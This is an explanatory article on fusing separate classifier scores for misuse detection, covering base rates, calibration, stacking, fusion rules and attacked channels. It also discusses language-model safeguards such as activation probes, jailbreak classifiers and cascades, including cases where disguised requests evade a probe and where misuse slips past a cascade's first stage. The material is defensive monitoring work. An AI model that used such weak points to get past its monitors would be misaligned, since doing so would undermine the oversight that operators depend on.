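# Combining separate classifier scores to detect misuse, and what happens when one input channel is missing or attacked

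## Channels, scores and combiners

A misuse detector is a program that screens posts, files, log-in attempts or requests to a language model and flags the ones that break a rule. Most of these items carry more than one kind of evidence, and each source of evidence is called a channel. A video post has a caption, pictures and a soundtrack. A request to a language model has its wording and the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing the request. Many operators train a separate classifier, called a base classifier, on each channel. A combiner, which is either a fixed rule or a small trained model, then turns the base classifiers' outputs into one combined score.

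Content moderation, safeguards for language models, malware detection and biometrics (where the misuse is impersonation) all use this arrangement, and the arithmetic is the same in each.

### Scores, thresholds and rare misuse

A base classifier outputs a score, a number that rises as an item looks more like misuse. The operator picks a threshold and flags every item that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of misuse that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A detector that flags everything detects 100% of misuse, so a detection rate means little without its false-positive rate.

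In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe activation probes, small classifiers that run on a language model's activations, which they built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. At its chosen threshold, the probe they selected flagged 91.4% of plainly worded attack requests, 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, and 6.7% of benign security questions that resemble attacks. A false-positive rate therefore depends on which benign prompts it is measured on, and an operator whose users mostly work in security should expect a rate nearer 6.7%.

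Whether 0.7% is low enough depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose 1% of a million posts are misuse, which makes 10,000 misuse posts and 990,000 benign ones. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9,000 misuse posts and 9,900 benign ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1% and the detection rate stays the same, the detector flags only 990 benign posts, and about nine in ten flags are right. The fraction of flags that are right is the detector's precision.

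Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives the general rule while studying tools that predict violent re-arrest among US defendants. Divide the detection rate by the false-positive rate to get the likelihood ratio of a flag. If a share π of items are misuse, a precision of at least α requires

likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

At a base rate of 1%, a detector needs a ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right and 891 for nine in ten to be right. The first detector above had a ratio of 90, so slightly fewer than half its flags were right. The Gemini probe's ratio on plain attacks and ordinary prompts is about 131, which would give a precision of 57% at the same base rate and 12% if one request in a thousand were an attack.

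Real base rates are often below 1%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08%. For a flagged item to be as likely to violate the rules as not, the flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 500 for the first category and about 1,300 for the second. By Meta's own count, about 9% of its enforcement actions on Facebook were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter of 2025. The two figures cover different periods but are broadly consistent, because when nearly all content is benign, even a tiny false-positive rate produces a noticeable share of wrong flags. With hundreds of billions of items a quarter, it can also produce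 a very large number of them.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that intrusion detection is useless without a low false-alarm rate, and finds that researchers still disagree about what "low" means. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends comparing detectors only over the range of false-positive rates that would be acceptable in practice. An average over all thresholds mostly reflects performance at settings that no operator would choose.

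Developers of safeguards for language models limit false positives when they tune their thresholds. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a filter against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), Anthropic's researchers first capped the false-positive rate, for instance at half a percentage point above the unguarded system on one set of multi-turn conversations. They then chose the thresholds that detected the most jailbreaks under those caps. The filter still raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say this limited the first system's practicality, and report that its successor flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues instead chose a threshold by weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily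 as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are so rare.

### Probabilities, log-odds and log-likelihood ratios

Evidence is easier to combine as log-odds than as probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability of misuse | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
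| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

To go back from log-odds L to a probability, compute 1/(1 + e^−L).

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the item is misuse than if it is benign. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-likelihood ratio is added to the item's log-odds. A log-likelihood ratio of zero means no evidence either way, and a negative value points towards benign use. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026), a paper on identifying who wrote disputed texts, describes the ratio as similarity divided by typicality. The denominator matters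 because a slang word that appears in half of all drug-dealing posts is not evidence of dealing if it also appears in half of all gardening posts.

Pollanen's ratio applies to a flag, so it treats every score above the threshold the same. A log-likelihood ratio for a single score gives the weight of evidence from a particular caption or image.

The *Tutorial on logistic-regression calibration and fusion* (2013) explains that a higher raw score from a classifier supports the hypothesis more than a lower one does, but that the score's absolute value usually can't be interpreted as a log-likelihood ratio. Calibration adjusts scores so that it can be. When calibrated scores are expressed as probabilities, 70% of the items that score 0.7 should be misuse.

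Even a calibrated probability depends on the base rate of the data used to calibrate it. Suppose a text classifier calibrated on a set that is half misuse gives a post 0.95. The log-odds are 2.94 and the prior log-odds in that set are 0, so the log-likelihood ratio is 2.94. On a platform where 1% of posts are misuse, the prior log-odds are −4.60, so the same evidence gives log-odds of −4.60 + 2.94 = −1.66, or a 16% probability of misuse.

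Calibration doesn't improve detection when a classifier works alone. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the detection rate and false-positive rate unchanged at the matching threshold. Calibration matters once there is a second classifier, because two scores need a common scale before they can be added. *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019) describes this problem for systems that recognise people by the region around the eye. Every comparison program has its own range of scores, but a log-likelihood ratio has the same meaning whichever program produced it.

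### A post with three channels

The example from here on is an invented post. On its platform, 1% of posts are misuse, so the post's log-odds of misuse are −4.60 before any classifier runs. The text has a log-likelihood ratio of 3.0, the image 2.5 and the audio 1.5. The combiner adds them up, each with a weight of 1.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Log-odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
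|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −4.60 | 1% |
| Text | 20.1 | −1.60 | 17% |
| Text and image | 12.2 | 0.90 | 71% |
| Text, image and audio | 4.5 | 2.40 | 92% |

The operator's threshold is log-odds of 0, a probability of one half, so the system flags the post. Alone, the text gives a probability of 17%, the image 11% and the audio 4%, so no single channel would have triggered the flag.

A log-odds threshold of 0 suits an operator who considers a wrong flag exactly as bad as a miss. An operator who considers a wrong flag nine times as bad as a miss would flag only at a probability of at least 90%, or log-odds of 2.20. That operator would still flag this post, because its score is only slightly above that threshold.

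Weights of 1 are right only if the log-likelihood ratios are well calibrated and the channels are independent within each class, meaning that the three scores vary independently among misuse posts and also among benign posts. The scores will still rise together across all posts, since misuse tends to raise each of them. If there is within-class correlation, plain addition counts part of the evidence twice. Ghatpande and colleagues, like most people in this position, then use logistic regression to learn the weights from examples.

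### Late fusion, early fusion and cascades

The example uses late fusion, in which a system combines the outputs of separate classifiers. *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017), a survey, lists averaging, voting, weighting by how noisy each channel is, and learned models among the ways to do this. Hard late fusion, as *Multimodal Classification via Modal-Aware Interactive Enhancement* (2024) calls it, combines only yes-or-no decisions, while soft late fusion combines scores. Hard fusion discards much of the information in the scores. In the example, all three classifiers would vote "benign" if the threshold for each channel were even odds.

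Early fusion instead feeds all the channels into one model, often by joining their features into a single long list. The model can then learn how a caption relates to a picture, which a combiner cannot recover from two scores alone. In *Rumor Classification through a Multimodal Fusion Framework and Ensemble Learning* (2023), which covers rumours made of text and images, early fusion performed best on both datasets. Late fusion came second, ahead of either channel alone. The paper's explanation is that training two models separately loses dependencies between the features. These results cover one task and one type of classifier, so they are weak evidence for a general ranking.

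Operators keep their classifiers separate partly because of data. A company may have millions of labelled captions and a few thousand labelled recordings, but far fewer posts with labels that take every channel into account. Separate classifiers can each use whatever labels exist for their own channel. Separation also helps when different teams are responsible for different classifiers. If one team maintains the text classifier and another buys the image classifier from a vendor, neither wants to retrain everything when the other changes something. *Employing Multimodal Machine Learning for Stress Detection* (2023) mentions two other advantages: each channel can have the type of model that suits it, and a missing channel is easier to handle.

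Anthropic's newer safeguard shows how a probe and an external classifier differ in when they need updating. Its probe runs on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards, so a new guarded model needs a new probe. Its second classifier, a fine-tuned copy of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads only the conversation and can stay the same. Probes also take far less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for a probe on a mid-sized open model, against about 8 billion for even a small external classifier. An operator may also want many detectors at once, each for a different kind of misuse. *GateWatch* (2026), a method for building compact probes with readable rules, includes a stress test with 1,000 of them running beside one language model.

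When one classifier needs much less compute than another, the two can form a cascade, in which the smaller one runs on everything and passes only suspicious items to the larger one. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. Their system treats requests that score below the lower threshold as benign and those above the upper threshold as attacks. It sends the rest to a large language model, whose classification replaces the probe's. The cascade could call the language model on fewer than 10% of requests and still miss fewer attacks than the language model did alone, though they warn that the error bars overlap for most of the settings they compared.

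A cascade can save less compute than expected if its first stage uses too much. In an earlier Anthropic version, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. Because the first stage ran on everything, it still accounted for about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe reduced the first stage's compute to almost nothing.

Cascades and late fusion are different, but one system can use both. In the version with the probe, about 5.5% of traffic goes to the second classifier, and for those exchanges the final score is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's, both on a log-odds scale. These weights sum to 1 and the example's sum to 3, but the difference matters little because multiplying every weight by the same number changes no decisions if the operator adjusts the threshold to match. The other 94.5% of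 traffic never reaches the combiner. The system therefore misses any misuse that the first stage clears, however strong the evidence in the second channel, so operators set the first threshold low and accept many unnecessary escalations.

### Noisy, missing and attacked channels

Three things can go wrong with the audio of the example post, and they call for different remedies.

When a recording is noisy, from wind for example, the classifier still returns a score, but the score is less informative and can be too high or too low. If the operator has calibrated the classifier on similar recordings, its log-likelihood ratios will be closer to zero, correctly reflecting the weaker evidence.

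The audio score may also be missing, because the post has no audio or because the classifier timed out. The operator then has to decide what the combiner receives instead. A log-likelihood ratio of 0 is the neutral value, because it adds nothing to the combined score. If the software instead reads an empty field as a *probability* of 0, that amounts to certainty that the post is benign.

In a single-channel attack, someone changes the audio but not the text or image in order to alter the combined decision. The audio classifier still produces a score, which may look normal, but the attacker chose the direction of its error.

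Research on combining channels has mostly dealt with noisy and missing channels rather than attacked ones. *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field's problems into noisy channels, missing channels, channels of unequal quality, and quality that varies from item to item, none of which involves an adversary. *Addressing Missing and Noisy Modalities in One Solution* (2026) adds that noise and missing channels often occur together and that handling them jointly remains an open problem. An operator can measure how often microphones fail and expect a similar rate next month, but attackers adapt to the detector. A missing channel can also be an attack, as when a user deliberately strips the soundtrack from a post.

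Tampering with an input channel can make misuse either harder or easier to detect. At one fixed threshold, the Gemini probe missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests and 42% of such requests that another language model had disguised. When Kramár and colleagues instead applied a collection of published jailbreaks to the plain requests, the probe missed only 2.4%.

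## How a combiner is learned from separate scores

Adding the scores directly, as in the example post, requires calibrated scores and channels that are independent within each class. Often neither condition holds, so many operators fit the combiner to labelled examples instead. The fitted combiner is still a sum, and Bayes' rule shows why.

### From Bayes' rule to logistic regression

Let x₁ to x_K be the evidence from K channels. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

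P(misuse | x₁ … x_K) / P(benign | x₁ … x_K) = P(misuse) / P(benign) × p(x₁ … x_K | misuse) / p(x₁ … x_K | benign)

The last fraction is the hard part. To estimate it directly, an operator would have to know how often each combination of caption, picture and soundtrack occurs among misuse posts and among benign ones. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, avoid this by assuming independence within each class, which they call conditional independence. The fraction then splits into K separate likelihood ratios, one per channel, and taking logarithms gives

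log-odds after all the evidence = prior log-odds + LLR₁ + … + LLR_K

where LLR stands for a channel's log-likelihood ratio.

Base classifiers usually output probabilities, which already include the prior. Adding the log-odds from K classifiers therefore counts the prior K times, and the operator has to subtract it K − 1 times. In the example, the three channels alone gave probabilities of 17%, 11% and 4%, or log-odds of −1.60, −2.10 and −3.10. These add up to −6.80, a probability of about 0.1%. Subtracting the two extra copies of the prior, 2 × (−4.60), gives 2.40, or 92%.

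Logistic regression keeps the sum but learns its coefficients:

log-odds of misuse = b + w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ to s_K are the base classifiers' scores, w₁ to w_K are weights and b is the intercept. Training finds the weights and intercept that make the known labels most probable. If the scores are calibrated log-likelihood ratios from independent channels, the best weights are all 1 and the best intercept is the prior log-odds, so the combiner is the Bayes sum. If one classifier's log-likelihood ratios are twice as large as they should be, its weight should be near 0.5. If two classifiers are copies of each other, their weights should add to 1 instead of 2.

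The intercept reflects the share of misuse in the training data. If a combiner was trained on a set that is half misuse and will be used on a platform where the share is 1%, the operator can subtract 4.60 from the intercept and keep the same weights. This assumes that misuse posts look the same in both places, and that benign posts do too.

### Stacking, step by step

To fit the weights, the operator needs scores for posts with known labels. The easiest ones to get are the posts that trained the base classifiers, but a classifier's scores on its own training data are misleadingly good. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed training the combiner only on predictions for items that the base classifiers had not seen. The usual procedure has five steps:

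1. Split the labelled posts at random into equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside, train every base classifier on the remaining folds, and record its scores for the fold set aside. Do this for each fold in turn.
3. Build a table with one row per post, containing the held-out score from each base classifier and the post's true label.
4. Train the combiner on that table.
5. Train each base classifier again on all the posts, and deploy these final versions with the combiner from step 4.

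Wolpert's worked examples set aside one item at a time, which for 10,000 posts would mean training every base classifier 10,000 times. Ting and Witten (2011) use ten folds in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, first published in 1999. With three base classifiers, that takes 34 training runs, of which 30 are for the temporary classifiers, three for the final ones and one for the combiner. The final classifiers are trained on slightly more data than the temporary ones whose scores trained the combiner, so the combiner's weights fit them only approximately.

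An invented example shows what goes wrong without the held-out scores. Suppose half the posts in a training set are misuse. The text classifier has memorised much of the set, so it is right on 99% of the training posts but only 60% of new ones. The image classifier is right on 80% of both. Each classifier outputs only "misuse" (+1) or "benign" (−1) and errs equally often on both classes, and their errors are independent. Logistic regression then gives each classifier a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its right answers to its wrong ones.

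| Scores used to train the combiner | Text weight | Image weight | Decision when the two disagree | Accuracy on new posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 4.60 | 1.39 | Follows the text | 60% |
| Held-out | 0.41 | 1.39 | Follows the image | 80% |

The combiner trained on in-sample scores discards the better classifier and is badly overconfident. When the two classifiers disagree, it assigns a 96% probability to the text classifier's answer, but that answer is right only 27% of the time on new posts.

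The same thing happens in regression, where the models predict a number instead of a class. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) considers a series of models in which each one contains all the simpler ones. The most complex model always fits the training data best, so choosing weights to minimize error on that data puts all the weight on it, however poorly it predicts new data.

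Operators who buy a classifier from a vendor can't retrain it fold by fold. They can instead fit the combiner on a reserved set of labelled posts that no base classifier trained on, although they may have to rely on the vendor's account of its training data. Reposts are a problem for both methods, because a classifier that memorised a meme in training looks better than it is if copies of that meme appear in the held-out data. All copies should therefore go into the same fold.

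### What the combiner should receive

Wolpert wrote that much of stacking was still "black art", because no firm rules existed for choosing the base classifiers, the combiner or the combiner's inputs. Ting and Witten tested the last two choices. They combined a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on ten datasets, using four types of combiner. Each combiner received either the base classifiers' predicted labels or their probabilities.

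A linear combiner that received probabilities did best. It had a lower error rate than the best single classifier, chosen by cross-validation, on nine datasets and tied with it on the tenth. On the largest dataset, with 20,000 items, it reduced the error rate from 25.0% to 20.7%. The same combiner given labels instead reached 23.2%, because a label doesn't show how confident the base classifier was.

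More flexible combiners didn't help. A decision tree given the same probabilities did worse than the best single classifier on seven of the ten datasets. A neural network matched the linear combiner's error rate on one dataset but took 4,790 seconds to train, compared with 2.9 for the linear combiner. Ting and Witten's results suggest that a weighted sum is enough, although Wolpert had expected large gains from more sophisticated combiners.

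That evidence applies only partly to misuse detection because all three base classifiers used the same features, whereas a moderation system's classifiers use different channels. The experiments also measured overall error, which is a poor guide to the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Fixed rules

A combiner can be a fixed rule instead of a learned one. The table applies five common rules to the example post. So that the prior doesn't affect the results, the probabilities assume that misuse and benign use are equally likely beforehand, which gives 95% for the text, 92% for the image and 82% for the audio.

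| Rule | How it combines the probabilities | Result for the example post |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Averages them | 90% |
| Product | Multiplies the probabilities of misuse, does the same for benign use, and compares the two products | 99.9% |
| Maximum | Takes the highest | 95% |
| Minimum | Takes the lowest | 82% |
| Vote | Counts the classifiers above their own thresholds | 3 of 3 |

The names are confusing because adding log-likelihood ratios is the *product* rule written in logarithms. The sum rule adds probabilities, so its result is never more confident than the most confident channel.

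Kittler and colleagues derive the product rule from conditional independence alone. To derive the sum rule, they also assume that no channel moves the probability far from the prior. Each channel's probability is then the prior multiplied by (1 + δ), with δ small, so when they multiply these out they can drop every term that contains two or more δs, which leaves a sum. They admit that this assumption will be unrealistic in most applications.

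It is especially unrealistic when misuse is rare. In the example, the text alone raises the probability of misuse from 1% to 17%, so δ is about 16. Their sum rule, with its correction for the prior, scores the post 0.30 for misuse and 0.70 for benign use. It therefore misses the post, even though the probability of misuse is 92%. An operator can lower the threshold to compensate, but the score is no longer a probability.

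Despite this, the sum rule did very well in their experiments. In the first, they verified the identity of 37 people from a frontal photograph, a profile and a voice recording. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors.

| Identity check | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Frontal face alone | 12.2% |
| Profile alone | 8.5% |
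| Voice alone | 1.4% |
| Sum | 0.7% |
| Median | 1.2% |
| Product | 1.4% |
| Minimum | 4.5% |
| Maximum | 12.2% |

With so few people, the gap between 0.7% and 1.4% amounts to less than one genuine user, so this experiment can't show that the sum rule is better than the product rule. In the second, more convincing experiment, four classifiers read 2,213 handwritten digits, and the best got 94.8% right. The sum rule got 98.1%, the median 98.2% and a majority vote 98.0%, while the product rule got 84.7%, less than any single classifier.

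Their explanation is that the product rule amplifies errors in the probabilities. Suppose classifier i outputs P_i + e_i, where P_i is the correct probability and e_i is its error. To a first approximation, the errors multiply the product by

1 + e₁/P₁ + … + e_K/P_K

and they multiply the sum by exactly

1 + (e₁ + … + e_K) / (P₁ + … + P_K)

In the product, each error is divided by a single probability, which is less than 1 and may be tiny, whereas in the sum, the errors are divided by the total of all the probabilities, which for the most probable class is usually more than 1.

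For example, suppose the prior odds are even and the correct probabilities of misuse for three channels are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05, but the third classifier outputs 0.01.

| Output of the third classifier | Product rule | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (correct) | 65% misuse | 58% misuse |
| 0.01 (error of −0.04) | 27% misuse | 57% misuse |

An error of four percentage points reverses the product rule's decision but barely changes the sum rule's. An output of exactly zero is worse for the product rule, because no evidence from the other channels can outweigh it. This happened with the digits, where some classifiers gave the correct digit a probability of 0.

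The product rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct and the channels are independent, so the argument does not show that averaging probabilities is better in general. In the digit results, the product rule does badly with classifiers that assign full probability to wrong answers, and calibration can fix much of that.

Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001), in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, prove that the two rules are equivalent for two classes and two classifiers when decisions are made at even odds. If p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities of misuse, p₁p₂ is greater than (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) exactly when p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1. A misuse detector with a strict limit on false positives uses a much higher threshold, where the rules can disagree even with only two channels.

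### Calibration before fusion

The commonest way to calibrate a classifier is Platt scaling, which is logistic regression with a single input. It takes raw scores for held-out items with known labels and fits

log-odds of misuse = a × s + b

where s is the raw score. Suppose an operator fits this to image scores from a set that is half misuse, and gets a = 1.5 and b = −0.5. A raw score of 2.0 then becomes 2.5. Since the prior log-odds in that set are 0, 2.5 is also the log-likelihood ratio. If only 10% of the set had been misuse, the intercept would have come out at −2.70 and the result at 0.30, and subtracting the prior log-odds of −2.20 would again give 2.5. The fitted curve approaches probabilities of 0 and 1 without reaching them, so a calibrated classifier can't override all the others by claiming certainty.

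Speaker recognition systems often calibrate and fuse scores in one step. Several programs compare the same two recordings, each program scoring on its own scale, and one logistic regression combines the scores into a single calibrated log-likelihood ratio. The 2013 *Tutorial on logistic-regression calibration and fusion* describes this method.

If the combiner is a logistic regression anyway, Platt scaling each channel beforehand changes nothing, provided that the channel's score enters as log-odds. The scaling multiplies the score by a constant and adds another, and the combiner's weight and intercept can do the same. Calibrating each channel separately is still useful for three reasons:

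- The fixed rules need it, since they have no weights to correct a channel's scale.
- It can use labels that exist for one channel only, which are often far more plentiful.
- When a team replaces its classifier, it can calibrate the new one to the same scale and leave the combiner as it is.

Probabilities should be converted to log-odds before they enter a logistic regression. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is 0.009 as a probability but 2.3 in log-odds, which is almost as much evidence as the image contributed in the example.

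### Non-negative weights

Logistic regression may give a channel a negative weight, so that a higher misuse score from that channel lowers the combined score. This usually happens when two classifiers' scores are strongly correlated and the combiner uses one to cancel noise in the other. The negative weight can improve the fit on the training data, but it depends on the correlation staying the same.

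In his 1996 work on stacked regressions, as Chen and colleagues recount, Leo Breiman found that unrestricted weights often overfitted even with held-out predictions, because all the models were predicting the same quantity and their outputs were highly correlated. He first tried limiting the total size of the weights, then settled on forbidding negative ones, which seemed to work best. He reasoned that non-negative weights that add up to 1 keep the combined prediction between the lowest and highest individual predictions. He didn't force the weights to add up to 1, but their sum came out close to it.

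Chen and colleagues prove both of Breiman's observations for a variant of his method applied to a series of nested regression models. Their stacked model predicts better than the best single model, and the advantage is largest when the data are noisy. The proof doesn't cover classifiers on separate channels.

Weights that add up to about 1 make sense in Breiman's setting because every model estimates the whole answer. Log-likelihood ratios from independent channels are separate pieces of evidence, so each weight should be near 1, and the weights for three channels should add up to about 3. Scaling them down to add up to 1 keeps the ranking of posts but understates the combined evidence, so the output can't be used as a probability.

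For classification, Ting and Witten found that requiring non-negative weights hardly affected accuracy. They fitted their linear combiner with no restrictions, without an intercept, and with non-negative weights, and the error rates differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on nine of the ten datasets. They still recommended non-negative weights because they are easier to interpret. Non-negative weights also suit misuse detection, because a negative weight would let someone lower the combined score by making one channel look more suspicious.

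A milder alternative is to penalise large weights but still allow negative ones. Ridge and lasso regression are the two standard ways to do this, and NTNU's course notes for *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning* list them as suitable when the base models' predictions are highly correlated.

### When plain averaging is as good

Learned weights should beat equal weights if there is enough data to estimate them and future traffic resembles the training data. The possible gain depends on how unequal the channels are.

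The table gives the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate for several weightings of two hypothetical channels. Within each class, the two channels' scores are independent of each other and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A channel's separation is the distance between its average misuse score and its average benign score.

| Separations of the two channels | Better channel alone | Weights 1:1 | Weights 2:1 | Best weights |
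|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9% | 18% | 16% | 18% (1:1) |
| 2 and 0.5 | 37% | 29% | 38% | 40% (4:1) |

When the channels are equally informative, equal weights are best. A combiner trained on few examples will miss them by some random amount, so it can only match plain averaging or do worse, though even a 2:1 weighting lowers detection by just two percentage points. Anthropic's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, described earlier, are close to equal. When one channel is much weaker, averaging detects 29% of misuse, less than the 37% that the better channel detects alone.

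Adding calibrated log-likelihood ratios avoids this problem without learned weights. In the second row, calibration multiplies each score by its channel's separation, which gives the best weighting, 4:1. The choice between a fixed and a learned combiner is therefore partly a choice about which labels to use. Calibration can learn each channel's scale from single-channel labels, and only the correction for within-class correlation requires posts with scores from every channel.

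In Ting and Witten's experiments, a majority vote, which requires no training, did better than the best single classifier on the seven datasets where the base classifiers were most alike in accuracy, and worse on the other three. On one dataset the base classifiers had error rates of 2.6%, 22.7% and 51.0%. The vote's error rate was 13.0%, while the learned combiner gave nearly all its weight to the best classifier and had an error rate of 2.5%. The learned combiner beat the vote on eight of the ten datasets, and its two losses were too small to be significant.

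Alkoot and Kittler, in *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, also found that voting got worse when a weaker classifier was added, because its vote counts as much as any other. The sum rule did not get worse, probably because a weak classifier's probabilities tend to stay near one half and so have little effect on the average.

There is less direct evidence that learned combiners fail on small datasets. Ting and Witten report that stacking did very poorly on two of them. On 214 samples of glass, its error rate was 28.4%, against 23.2% for bagging, which takes a plain vote among many decision trees. On 351 radar readings, the rates were 9.7% and 7.9%. They attribute the poor results to cross-validation, which gives poor estimates when data are scarce. However, the bagged ensembles contained 50 trees and the stacked ones contained three classifiers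 of different types, so the methods differed in more than the combiner.

An operator with few labels can start from the plain sum of calibrated log-likelihood ratios and penalise weights that move away from 1. With a few dozen misuse posts the weights will barely move, and with thousands the data will outweigh the penalty.

### Two comparisons on moderation data

Fernández García, Amigó Cabrera and Cardeñoso Payo (2025), in *ECA-SIMM-UVa at EXIST 2025*, compared several combiners for a competition on detecting sexism in Spanish and English TikTok videos. The training set had 2,524 videos and the test set had 674. They trained one classifier on the soundtrack, one on the images, and three on text: the text supplied with the dataset, their own transcript of the speech, and the words visible on screen.

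In cross-validation, the classifiers' F1 scores, which balance precision against the detection rate, were 0.58 for audio, 0.59 for images, 0.65 for on-screen text, 0.66 for the transcript and 0.74 for the supplied text. Labelling every video "not sexist" would have scored 0.34.

Three rules were tried for combining the classifiers' yes-or-no decisions. The "one is enough" rule labels a video sexist if any classifier does. The voting rule requires a majority. The third rule is learned from the training videos. It estimates how often videos with each possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs are sexist, and labels a video accordingly.

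| Rule | Classifiers | F1 in cross-validation | F1 on the test set | Rank among 41 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pattern table | All five | 0.744 | 0.664 | 7th |
| Voting | Supplied text, audio, images | 0.736 | 0.683 | 3rd |
| One is enough | Supplied text, audio, images | 0.735 | 0.694 | 1st |

The ranking reversed on new data, and the learned rule's score fell furthest. Fernández García and colleagues attribute the reversal to some bias in their estimates during training. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since five classifiers produce 32 possible patterns and some must have been rare among the training videos. The mix of languages can't explain why all three scores fell, because the test set had a larger share of English videos, on which every entry did better.

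These results only weakly support fixed rules. The learned rule also used two more classifiers than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. A difference of 0.03 on 674 videos may be partly chance. The winning entry also did very little combining, because its audio and image thresholds were so high that few videos exceeded them. In cross-validation, "one is enough" scored almost exactly the same as the supplied text alone.

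In a separate part of the competition, systems had to predict how the human annotators' opinions were divided. The team compared logistic regression with a weighted sum whose weights they had also optimised. The measure was cross-entropy, which penalises inaccurate probabilities, so lower scores are better. With all five classifiers, logistic regression scored 0.838 on the test set and the weighted sum 0.839. Logistic regression with three classifiers scored 0.848. These entries ranked 15th, 17th and 18th of 35. On the Spanish videos alone the order was again reversed, and logistic regression with three classifiers did best. The two parts of the competition used different measures, so comparing their results can't establish whether logistic regression would have beaten "one is enough".

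Koushik, Kanojia and Treharne (2025), in *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection*, tested one approach to detecting hateful videos and memes. They trained a classifier on the channels' combined embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that pretrained models use to represent text, images and sound. On videos, this improved F1 by 9.9 percentage points over earlier work. It performed poorly on memes, where the hateful meaning can depend on reading the picture and caption together. This is early fusion, which combines embeddings rather than scores, so the result doesn't help an operator choose between a learned combiner and a fixed rule.

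## When classifiers that err differently improve detection

A combiner can beat its best base classifier only if the other classifiers add information that the best one lacks. If two classifiers give every post the same score, combining them detects no more misuse than using one alone, whatever the weights. Two equally good classifiers whose mistakes are unrelated can together detect nearly three times as much misuse as either does alone. Most real pairs fall between these cases, depending on how good each classifier is and how strongly their scores correlate within each class.

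### Two equally good classifiers

Suppose two classifiers each produce normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Each classifier's average score is 0 for benign items and d for misuse, so its separation is d. Within each class, the two classifiers' scores have a correlation of r.

Averaging the two scores leaves the class means at 0 and d, but it changes the spread. The variance of the average is (1 + 1 + 2r)/4, or (1 + r)/2. Dividing d by the square root of that variance gives the separation of the averaged score:

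separation = d × √(2/(1 + r))

The gain comes entirely from the smaller spread. If one classifier overrates a benign post and the other doesn't, the average stays fairly low. If r is 1, both overrate the same posts by the same amount and the average is no better than either score.

For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold has to be 3.09 standard deviations above the benign mean. The detection rate is then Φ(separation − 3.09), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The table shows the results for d = 2.

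| Classifiers used | Separation | Detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 2.00 | 14% |
| Two, r = 0.9 | 2.05 | 15% |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 2.31 | 22% |
| Two, r = 0 | 2.83 | 40% |

Even a moderate correlation of r = 0.5 removes about two-thirds of the possible gain. The proportional gain also depends on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one classifier detects 37% and two independent ones detect 69%, which is less than double.

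An operator can instead use the gain to reduce false positives. Two independent classifiers can match the single classifier's 14% detection rate while flagging about one benign item in 22,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the single classifier.

If N classifiers each have separation d and every pair has the same correlation r, their combined separation is d × √(N/(1 + (N − 1)r)). As N grows, this approaches d/√r. With d = 2 and r = 0.5, the limit is 2.83, which is the separation two independent classifiers would give, so adding more of these correlated classifiers can't do better than that.

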